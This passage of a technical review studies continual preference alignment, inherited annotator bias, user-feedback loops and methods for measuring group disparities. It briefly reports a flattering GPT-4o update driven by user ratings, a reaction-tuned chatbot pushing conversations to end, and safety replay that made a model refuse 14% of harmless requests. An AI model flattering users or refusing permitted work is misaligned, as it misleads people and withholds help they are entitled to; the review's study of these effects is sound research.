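COPR keeps the model's replies more varied than DPO with replay does, which should help a later group. On a measure of distinct word pairs, replies scored 0.42 after DPO with replay and 0.66 after COPR, compared with 0.69 for human text. Later training can build on a behaviour that the policy still shows occasionally, such as apologising.

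### LifeAlign and the directions of earlier updates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, change both the loss and what happens to the weights after each round. If m is the DPO margin, meaning the implied reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, their focal loss is:

−(1 − σ(m))² · log σ(m)

The squared factor reduces the effect of pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with confidence. The gradient from a pair with σ(m) = 0.9 is 3% as large as it would be under DPO, compared with 60% at σ(m) = 0.5 and 122% at σ(m) = 0.1.

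After each task, LifeAlign also moves 20% of the training pairs into a replay buffer and mixes the buffer into the next round. Suppose the first round comes from contractors who all prefer the direct refusal, and an equally large second round comes from new users who all prefer the apology. The second round then contains one old pair for every five new ones. With DPO, the implied preference for the direct refusal would settle at 17%, the old pairs' share of the data. With the focal loss it would settle at about 35%, because the outnumbered pairs regain weight as the policy moves away from them. The loss would help the new users in the same way if they were outnumbered. The buffer has a fixed size and discards its oldest pairs first, so it would lose the contractors' pairs before the new users' pairs.

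The projection step has a longer memory. LifeAlign trains with low-rank adaptation, and when a round ends it treats the change in the adapter's weights as a draft. It removes minor components of the draft as noise, keeping at least 90% of its energy (the sum of squared singular values). It then splits the remainder into a part that lies along the changes made in earlier rounds and a part perpendicular to all of them. The change it finally makes is:

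perpendicular part + λ · part along earlier changes, with λ = 0.5

Li and colleagues regard the part of an update that lies along earlier changes as a potential conflict, but the most direct way to undo an early bias also lies along those changes. If the contractors' round changed the weights by v, the correction is −v, and LifeAlign would apply only half of it. If the next round tried to remove the rest, it would again remove only half, leaving a quarter of the original change. The rule ignores sign, so it would also halve an update that strengthened the contractors' preference.

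How much this matters depends on how far real updates overlap. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* reports that after a model was trained on one objective with DPO, its update for a second objective was almost exactly perpendicular to the adapter from the first, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.004. These cosines mostly compare the second update with the first adapter's random starting values, so they don't show that the projection would have almost nothing to shrink. The first adapter's length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs, regardless of the data, and the usual random starting values for an adapter of that size have a length of about 48.9 before training.

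A second, more informative test in the same study compared the gradients of the two objectives and also found cosines close to zero, from −0.007 to 0.028. However, the objectives didn't contradict each other the way two groups might. The helpfulness and harmlessness data, for instance, contained no pairs with flipped labels. If the new users reversed the contractors' verdict on the same two replies, the DPO gradients for an undecided policy would point in exactly opposite directions. The projection would probably have little effect when two groups care about different things and the most effect when they disagree about the same thing.

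LifeAlign's benchmark has six datasets, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.7 with LifeAlign, 32.2 with simple replay and 38.0 when it trained on all six datasets together, averaged over two measures of word overlap and a language model's ratings. Backward transfer was 0.9 points with LifeAlign, −4.5 with replay and −13.4 with neither. Most of LifeAlign's improvement came from denoising and projection. By the language model's ratings, backward transfer was −4.5 with the focal loss alone, zero with denoising and projection alone, and 1.3 with all three.

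In the same comparison, CPPO had a backward transfer of −8.4, although it had improved on its first task in its developers' own experiment. Results on forgetting evidently depend heavily on the tasks, so these scores may not carry over to a change of user group.

### An early bias in image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers come closer to isolating an inherited bias. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) trained classifiers on a sequence of tasks and varied only how biased one of the tasks was. In one dataset, each task had ten kinds of object to recognise. To bias a task, they converted up to 99% of the training images to grey for five of the kinds and kept the same proportion in colour for the other five, so that a classifier could use colour as a shortcut. They measured the bias as the share of correct answers that became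 wrong when they changed only whether the image was in colour.

In an initial experiment with two tasks, the first task was biased and the second was balanced. Under plain fine-tuning, 11.5% of correct answers on the second task depended on colour, compared with 10.7% when neither task was biased. Methods against forgetting, including EWC, replay, and a method that freezes the weights used by earlier tasks, widened this small gap of 0.8 points. The gap generally grew as the methods favoured stability more strongly.

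Training on a biased second task also made classifiers rely more on colour in the first task. This effect grew with plasticity and was greatest under plain fine-tuning. A developer who gives up retention to escape the contractors' influence therefore exposes earlier users to any flaws in the latest data.

In a sequence of ten tasks, a bias in the first was usually still detectable in the tenth, although every task after the first was balanced. Biases also added up, so a classifier depended more on colour in the fifth task when more of the first four had the colour bias. In another test, with photographs of faces, a gender bias from the first task and a bias about smiling from the second both appeared in the third.

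In an earlier version of the study, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), plain fine-tuning on balanced face data, without a method against forgetting, removed the gender bias from the first task. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* that overlooked biases lead continual learners to rely on shortcuts.

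This is the best available evidence that retention itself can prolong a bias, because the comparison changes only the early data. It is still far from showing the same for language models. Colour was irrelevant to the right answer, but a contractor's preference is a real preference. New users may also actively disagree with the contractors, while the later images were neutral about colour.

### The case for retention

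Without retention, the company's model could lose behavior that everyone wants to keep, such as refusing harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse such requests and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66% of harmful requests, although nothing in the mathematics data was harmful. When they replayed 250 stored safety examples together with the safe model's original outputs, it complied with 0.5%, and its mathematics score was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. When they used EWC instead of replay, it complied with 45% of harmful requests.

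*Unforgotten Safety* also suggests that replay can preserve a behavior even when far more examples teach the opposite. With 250 stored examples replayed during fine-tuning, the model complied with only 4.8% of harmful requests, although 1,500 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples (30%) were harmful. The same method could presumably keep the new users from undoing a preference for direct refusals, if the company stored examples of it.

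Even retaining safety had a drawback, because the model also refused more harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, the model with replay refused 14% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, compared with 1% for the model without it. A method that kept the model's internal states close to those of the safe model balanced safety and unnecessary refusals better, with 3% of the harmless requests refused. But when the share of harmful data reached 20%, this method failed, and the model complied with 56% of harmful requests.

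*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* points out that the usual methods against forgetting are meant to protect task performance rather than alignment. Alssum and colleagues addressed this by treating safety as a task with its own stored examples. The company could do the same, and would also have to decide which of the contractors' preferences to store.

Continual preference alignment may need less retention than the standard methods provide, because preferences that don't conflict often survive without it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned three compatible preferences, each from 500 exchanges with simulated users, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. When a simulated user's preference changed, the model quickly reversed what it had learned. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, which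 used no retention method, found that training on honesty slightly improved the instruction-following a model had learned earlier. But accuracy on the helpfulness pairs, which had risen from 50% to 66%, fell to 55% after harmlessness training.

If compatible preferences mostly persist without retention methods, those methods make the most difference where old and new preferences conflict. In those cases, they protect safety rules but would also do the most to prolong the contractors' influence.

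The case for protecting earlier users' preferences is stronger when those users belong to small groups. Suppose a few of the contractors were blind and marked down replies full of tables, which their screen readers handled badly. If few of the new users are blind, later training could easily erase that preference. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a widely used reinforcement learning method, which scores each reply relative to a group of replies, already favors dominant preferences and suppresses minority ones. Including the blind contractors' stored comparisons in later training would encourage the model to keep avoiding tables.

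Methods against forgetting can preserve only what the starting models or the stored data contain. If the first reward model averaged away the blind contractors' judgements, a penalty for departing from that model would preserve the majority's preference for tables.

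## How later feedback comes to reflect the same group

The definition of inherited group bias, B, holds the later comparisons fixed, but in a live product they depend partly on the assistant. It writes the replies that people compare, and it can also affect which users stay, which of them give feedback, and what they come to like. New feedback may then lean towards the contractors' taste even though no contractor gave it. This bias would be in addition to B, and retraining from scratch wouldn't remove it because it would be in the data.

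### Users who leave

Suppose 70% of the assistant's users share the contractors' taste for direct refusals and the other 30% prefer apologies. In each round, 95% of the first group and 85% of the second keep using the assistant. Nobody new joins, and nobody changes their preference. Out of every 100 original users, 54 from the first group and 13 from the second remain after five rounds, so the smaller group falls from 30% of users to about 20%. If each user supplies one comparison per round, a reward model fitted to the latest comparisons scores the direct refusal 1.40 points higher than the apology, up from 0.85 at the start.

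The example keeps retention constant, but an assistant that drifts towards the majority should lose the minority faster. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this loop. A group's risk, R, is the average loss its members experience from the current model. The expected number of users in group k changes from round t to the next according to:

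N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · ν(R_k(t)) + b_k

The retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their risk rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss over the current users. A larger group has more weight in that average, so it tends to get a lower loss, keep more of its members and grow further.

This can make training unfair even if it starts out fair. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size want opposite things. Suppose one group wants an assistant with a directness of 1 and the other wants −1, the loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). Training that minimizes average loss sets directness to 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. But if one group gains a small lead in numbers, the lead grows by about 10% per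 round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that an equal balance is unstable if the groups' losses depend strongly enough on their proportions and departures depend strongly enough on losses.

A biased first model can have a lasting effect on who gives feedback, even if later models inherit none of its weights or data. Suppose the two groups start at equal size and receive equal numbers of newcomers, but the first model is at 0.2 instead of 0. Every later model is trained from scratch on the current users. The favoured group makes up 60% of users after five rounds and 66% after ten. If the first model had been at 0, the group would have stayed at 50%. Retention in this example is much lower than most products would see, since even a balanced model loses 63% of its users each round.

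In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier for two groups that began with similar accuracy and each received 1,000 newcomers per round. In most runs, random fluctuations were enough to make one group's accuracy fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. Few developers update a model that often, but a product with a new checkpoint every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would reach 300 updates in about two months.

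Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over many possible reweightings of the data. The developer allows every reweighting within a chosen chi-square distance of the original data. A distance of (1/α − 1)² covers any group that makes up at least a fraction α of users, so the developer needs a lower bound on the smallest group's size but no group labels. In practice, training minimises the average of:

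max(loss − η, 0)²

Robust training ignores examples with a loss below the threshold η and gives disproportionate weight to larger losses above it. Suppose 90% of users want −1, 10% want 1, and the loss is the distance from the value each user wants. Training on average loss gives −1, while robust training gives a point near 0. In the simulated classification task, robust training kept the worse-off group's accuracy at about 80%.

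The team also tested the remedy with people, using an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They built five models with each training method, varying the mix of dialects, and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each retype ten tweets from one dialect. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. When the team put these answers into their model of retention, robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority's figures fell slightly.

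The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and the team simulated users leaving instead of observing it. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that robust training can please minority users than that ordinary training drives them away. Workers' comments suggested that they especially valued slang completion, so the gain may not transfer to other tasks.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can plant high-loss examples that look like a minority group. In preference data, annotators who contradict themselves would produce high losses too, so the method could amplify their mistakes along with the new users' preference for apologies. The method also can't give weight to people who have already left.

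Common fairness rules don't necessarily keep people from leaving. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied a similar model of retention for decisions such as approving loans in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. If a group is treated better as its share grows while the other group is treated worse, and the system starts with almost no people, a change in the groups' proportions continues in the same direction. This can happen even if the developer requires equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or the same cut-off score for both groups. If people leave because of errors, requiring equal average loss prevents this, because both groups then leave at the same rate.

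The rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave. If users in Japan leave because refusals feel rude, making the assistant equally accurate in Japanese and English won't keep them.

Some evidence suggests that people leave assistants that serve them badly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the share of thumbs-down ratings on a user's first day with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the return rate for a research assistant called Asta was 62.3% for reports that a language model judged good and 54.7% for those it judged poor.

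Both associations are modest, whereas the gap between 95% and 85% retention in the example corresponds to 70% lower odds of staying, so the example may exaggerate the speed of the loop. But most dissatisfied users never press thumbs-down, so the Meta figure could understate how much dissatisfaction matters. Neither analysis compares groups of users.

### Users who stay but rarely give ratings

Most users give no explicit feedback. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat assistant for developers rated 0.6% of its turns, and Asta's users rated fewer than 2% of its reports. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) describes a writing tool in which students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Of the 259 students who rated anything, 71 supplied about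 two thirds of the ratings.

When so few people respond, differences in their willingness to respond strongly affect whose preferences the feedback reflects. In the retention example, users who prefer apologies make up 20% of those left after five rounds. If they rate replies half as often as the others, they supply only 11% of the ratings. But if dissatisfaction makes them rate three times as often, they supply 42% and are overrepresented in the feedback.

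An inherited bias would tend to correct itself if the people it annoys complain, and to persist if they stop using the feedback buttons. Either could happen. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, although the corrected estimate was 83%. On those figures, a bad answer was nine or ten times as likely as a good one to get a rating. In the student writing tool, by contrast, 92% of ratings were likes.

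The clearest differences so far in who gives feedback are between frequent and occasional users. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had already used AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak (Cramér's V of about 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1). Region was slightly more strongly associated with writing comments (0.19), but otherwise each kind of feedback was spread fairly evenly across demographic groups. The respondents were early adopters, most of whom said they had given feedback, so the survey can't show how often ordinary users give it.

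*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey about chat assistants, where 81% of those who finished were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. If the contractors' style makes the assistant less useful in Egypt, people there may use it less and so rate it less often, even if they never quit.

The ratings alone may not reveal such a difference. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated selective ratings on a public dataset and tried to recover the true share of good answers. The simple average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Reweighting by topic reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when it used rough prior information about how often people give each kind of rating. Without that information, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. A topic with few thumbs-up could have bad answers or satisfied users who don't bother to rate them.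 The company would face the same ambiguity if it received few complaints from Egypt.

Han and colleagues show how a single round of training on selective feedback can change a model's behavior. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, which were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a chat. A policy that gave this reward substantial weight received 28% more Love reactions in a live test. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, the uses that already attracted the most reactions. The policy's helpfulness score fell, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user did not want to leave. If the next round trained on reactions to this policy, those uses would probably supply an even larger share of the data.

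The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad result is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the offline evaluations looked good and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared a weakness with the training signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

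The episode shows that feedback from self-selected users can help push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want, and that more feedback of the same kind may not reveal the problem. It doesn't show that one group of users gained at another's expense, because OpenAI published no breakdown of who gave the ratings, the ratings were only one of several changes in the update, and a representative sample might have liked flattery just as much. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update also shows that a developer watching for a problem can interrupt such a loop.

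The people who give ratings can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by telling the user whom to break up with. These conversations made up a growing share of the rated interactions and received a thumbs-up more often than average. The team couldn't tell whether users had changed, had become more willing to confide in Claude, or whether different users were giving ratings. They suggest the last could happen even if the user base stayed the same, because fewer people complain about basic failures as models improve, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

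None of these studies measures how often different cultural or language groups rate a deployed assistant. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) says there is little research on how users experience feedback tools. Its review of 32 AI products found hard-to-find feedback buttons and unclear wording. Both could plausibly discourage people who use the assistant in a second language from giving feedback. A company could instead infer satisfaction from what users write next, which would cover many more users. However, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of such messages helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

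### Users who come to agree with the model

Users may also stay, give feedback and gradually adopt the assistant's habits. If people in Japan get used to direct refusals and start to prefer them, their comparisons will favour the contractors' style. The feedback would then accurately reflect what they now like, so neither better sampling nor a higher response rate would reveal the assistant's influence.

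*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a feedback loop in which one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a noisy observation and combines it with the language model's latest estimate, and the language model learns from everyone's combined estimates. People treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already incorporates their own estimates, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

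The strength of the loop depends on two trust levels. The language model counts each person's stated confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its full value, and each person counts the language model's at a fraction λ₂. Confidence that passes from the language model to all the people and back is multiplied by:

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If the product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest observations are then never corrected, and the group settles on a false value. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets larger.

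An opinion that the language model holds before the first round can represent the source group in this model. Above the threshold, that opinion is amplified along with everything else and keeps a fixed share of the final result. Below the threshold, new observations eventually make its share negligible. The model fits tastes less closely than facts, because there is no true answer about apologies for new users to keep observing. Their upbringing and daily conversations would have to supply the new observations instead.

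The team also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from Reddit debates. Another copy read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the team told the simulated people how much to trust the summary and gave them no new evidence. It also used one language model for every role, so tendencies shared by the copies could account for some of the convergence.

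Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version. When the team followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, they estimated a loss of variety after updates on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

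These results only weakly support the loop. A new version may attract different tasks, and people who raise a narrower range of moral topics haven't necessarily adopted the model's opinions about them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials. They also cite experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, which supports the half of the loop where models influence users. No study has shown that users' preferences move towards those of a model's first annotators and then return to the model through training.

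### When the loops weaken

If the company pays a panel to judge replies and decides how many people come from each country, the mix of comparisons no longer changes when users leave or don't use the feedback buttons. Meta's social chat model, whose rewards come mainly from trained annotators, should be fairly well protected from such changes. But panel members who use the assistant at home may still pick up its habits.

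Newcomers slow the loss of a group but may not stop it. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the ratio between two groups eventually equals the ratio of their newcomers multiplied by the inverse ratio of their departure rates. If 30% of newcomers prefer apologies, and users who prefer them keep leaving at 15% per round while the others leave at 5%, the group that prefers apologies settles at 12.5% of users instead of shrinking towards zero. To hold it at 30%, the company would need 56% of its newcomers to come from that group. The assistant also hasn't yet influenced newcomers' preferences, though a similar product may have.

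People with no alternative, such as employees whose firm provides only one assistant, can't leave even if it serves them badly. That stops the first loop, but they can still ignore the feedback buttons, and they are exposed to the assistant's style for longer than people who can quit. Whether they adopt that style may depend on how much they trust the assistant. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, users who work with an assistant every day but don't trust it much can keep the loop below its threshold.

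## Detecting inherited group bias

Overall scores can improve while one group's results get worse. Suppose the accuracy of the company's reward model on held-out comparisons rises from 70% to 74% over several rounds. If a fifth of those comparisons come from new users, accuracy could have fallen from 64% to 60% on their comparisons while rising from 71.5% to 77.5% on the rest.

Automatic evaluators can hide the bias too. If the company judges replies with a reward model that learned from the contractors, a policy that begins to apologise will appear to get worse. Using another developer's reward model may not help, since the models Elle tested ranked demographic groups in similar orders despite different training data. The company therefore needs judgements from the new users.

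### Results by group and round

The simplest improvement is to report two figures for each group after every round. Reward model accuracy is the share of the group's held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen reply higher. Policy win rate is how often the group's members prefer the policy's reply to a baseline reply. The baseline replies must stay the same in every round, or a falling win rate could mean that the baseline improved. The invented figures below end with the 15-point gap from the earlier example.

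| Measure | Group | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | Contractors | 74% | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| Reward model accuracy | New users | 56% | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Policy win rate | Contractors | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Policy win rate | New users | 50% | 55% | 58% | 60% |

The company can also calculate forgetting and backward transfer for each group. If s_G(t) is group G's score after round t, T is the last round, and k is the round in which the group's feedback first entered training, then:

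forgetting = (highest s_G(t) before round T) − s_G(T)

backward transfer = s_G(T) − s_G(k)

On win rate, the contractors' forgetting is 3 points and their backward transfer is −3. The new users' forgetting is −2, because their score is still rising, and their backward transfer is +5. The average backward transfer is +1, which looks healthy but doesn't show the gap between the two groups. People in a country that joined only in the last round have no backward transfer yet, so their row needs to be tracked for longer.

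The table doesn't show what caused the gap. The contractors' lead could come from bias in the models or the data, but it could also arise because contractors agree with each other more than members of the other groups do. If 70% of a group prefers one reply to another, no reward model can predict more than 70% of the group's choices on that pair, so even a model that fits each group perfectly will be less accurate for a group with more varied tastes.

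### Comparing different starting models

To isolate the cause, the company would train three pairs of policy and reward model, one on the contractors' comparisons, one on the new users' comparisons and one on an equal mixture of the two. It would then put all three pairs through identical later rounds.

In the earlier example, B was 17 points when the new users replaced the contractors. If the balanced start led to final win rates of 71% for the contractors and 65% for the new users, B measured against that start would be 9 points. The 6-point gap between the groups would remain even though neither had a head start, so changing the starting group would not remove it.

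No published study appears to have run this test with human feedback over several rounds. For the policy, the closest study is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They took 200 OpinionQA survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, and trained on paraphrases of half of them. They made 11 starting policies from Llama 3.1 8B by raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. Their agreement score is the Democratic share of the answers that match either party's most common answer, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the starting policies.

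The team then gave every starting policy the same range of later training. After a second round of SFT, the starting policy made little difference, and all 11 policies became evenly balanced when the later data were 40–60% Democratic. After DPO on evenly split data, the policies stayed close to their original partisan balance. Rebalancing the most partisan ones required a clear majority of opposing answers. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this, since evenly split feedback leaves the starting odds unchanged.

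Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same question, also preserved much of the starting preference. This was probably because of sampling. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and if all eight chose the wrong option, they all received zero reward and training had nothing to reinforce. A KL penalty can't be the reason, because the team didn't use one with GRPO.

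More of the starting preference survived when DPO and GRPO both followed SFT. When DPO came before GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama policies, 5 Qwen policies and 8 OLMo policies never became balanced, whatever the final mixture. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the combination of methods. But the middle stage used the same mixture of answers as the first, so the source group shaped two stages instead of one, and the extra exposure could explain the result. The contrast between SFT and DPO is uncertain too, because the learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT.

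A further check weakens the results as evidence about opinions. When the team reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of training usually reversed too, so policies trained on more Democratic answers gave more Republican ones. The policies had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to choose. The experiment still shows that later training can fail to remove the effects of earlier training, but it used no reward model and no judgements from individual people.

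Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test for reward models in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*. They studied federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices and a server averages the model updates. Each of their 40 simulated users preferred either simple or expert-level replies, and either humorous or serious ones, which made four groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 users. They trained one starting reward model by drawing users at random and another by drawing about equally from all four groups. They then tuned a separate copy of each model for every user, on that user's own comparisons.

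After ten steps of tuning, average accuracy was 62% from the random start and 92% from the balanced one. The random start was unbalanced and had scored the small groups' preferred replies so far below the alternatives that ten steps couldn't reverse the order. But doubling the random start's training from 200 to 400 rounds brought it to 91% after ten steps, and after 80 steps the two starts were level at about 94%. In this simulation, imbalance slowed later learning but didn't prevent it. Imbalance might be harder to correct in continual alignment, which pools everyone's comparisons, because the small groups' corrections would have to compete with other people's preferences.

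### Controls, repeats and cost

Both groups should judge the same pairs of replies, so that the starting datasets differ only in which reply each group preferred. The company should then check that the starting models differ, because the difference can be small. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than those trained on men's, but the pooled effect was only 0.035.

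The later data must contain nothing that the starting models wrote. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on subjects unrelated to opinions, such as arithmetic and common sense, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' side in every combination tested. If the company let its old assistant write worked mathematics solutions for the next round, those solutions might also pass on the assistant's bias.

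Some differences between runs will be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The method it adapts also includes cases with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect one. For the company, the null test would compare repeated runs from the same start, and the known effect could be a deliberately planted preference. To conclude that there is no meaningful inherited bias, the company would also have to set a limit in advance, such as 3 points, and show that B lies within it, since a nonsignificant result alone isn't enough.

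Liu and colleagues repeated their main training paths with three random seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. If the company's satisfaction gap had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 11 points, and even a B of 17 could be due to chance. Five runs from each start would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

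Three starts, with five runs each and three later rounds per run, require 45 rounds of training, which few companies would pay for with their largest model. Smaller models make the test affordable. By training small adapters on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues could compare 605 combinations of start, method and final mixture for each base model. Results from small models may not hold at full size, since Ji and colleagues saw larger models lose their alignment training faster. Running the test at two or three sizes would at least show whether B grows or shrinks with scale.

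Models with equal scores at the start can still diverge in later rounds, so those rounds need to be run. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models matched on instruction following, refusals and ability after SFT diverged under an identical update because their last stretch of pretraining had differed. Policies with equal scores at the end can also behave differently. Among the Llama policies that finished evenly balanced after two stages, an instruction to give the other side's answer changed 58% of the relevant answers if the policy had also started balanced, but only 5–7% if it had started partisan. Only three of these policies had started balanced, but the result suggests that a policy's history can matter even after the gap has closed.

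### How many comparisons are enough

To tell an accuracy of p₁ in one group from p₂ in another, the company needs roughly this many comparisons from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,375 comparisons per group, while telling 70% from 60% takes about 350.

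The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of calculation, carries a warning that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. If each annotator gives m comparisons and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, the company must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.05 and 20 comparisons each, it needs about 2,700 comparisons from 134 people. With 100 comparisons each, it needs about 8,200 from 82 people. With fewer than 69 people per group, no number of comparisons would be enough.

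*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

Measuring B takes more data than measuring a gap, because B is the difference between two gaps. With separate comparisons for each group and each start, detecting a B of 5 points in reward model accuracy would take about 11,000 human judgements. But two reward models can score the same comparisons, and if they disagree on 20% of the pairs, about 2,500 judgements are enough. Sharing comparisons helps less with policies, since people have to judge each policy's replies separately.

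A table covering three countries, four time points and two measures has 24 cells, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing were wrong. The company should either correct for the number of tests or choose the few that matter before looking at the results.

### An audit of nine reward models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured group gaps in nine public reward models. Their agreement rate α(s) is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the members of group s favour the same reply. The disparity for an attribute such as age is the largest difference between any two of its groups:

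Δ = max |α(sᵢ) − α(sⱼ)|

Religion usually had the largest disparity, from 7.8 to 16.1 points across models. The disparity ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 points for location and from 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. Two of the reward models shared a Mistral base but were trained on different preference data, and their disparities for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. This suggests that preference training affects the disparities, though the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

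Δ is hard to compare across attributes because it tends to grow with the number of groups. If ten groups each supplied 200 comparisons and all had a true agreement rate of 65%, chance alone would produce a Δ of about 10 points. With three such groups, it would be about 6 points. One model's 10.1-point disparity for religion was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), while another model's 4.4-point disparity for age was (p < 0.001). These p-values come from a test that treats all pairs as independent. Many pairs came from the same person, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.

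Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the rewards those answers received. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, against −7.1 for Muslim answers and −7.2 for Buddhist ones. This evidence is less convincing than the comparison with real people's choices, since a low score may only reflect a poor impersonation by GPT-4o.

The team then used such answers to reduce the disparities. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), takes pairs of answers from different groups that the reward model scores very differently, and minimises:

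(1 − λ) · E[(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))²] + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

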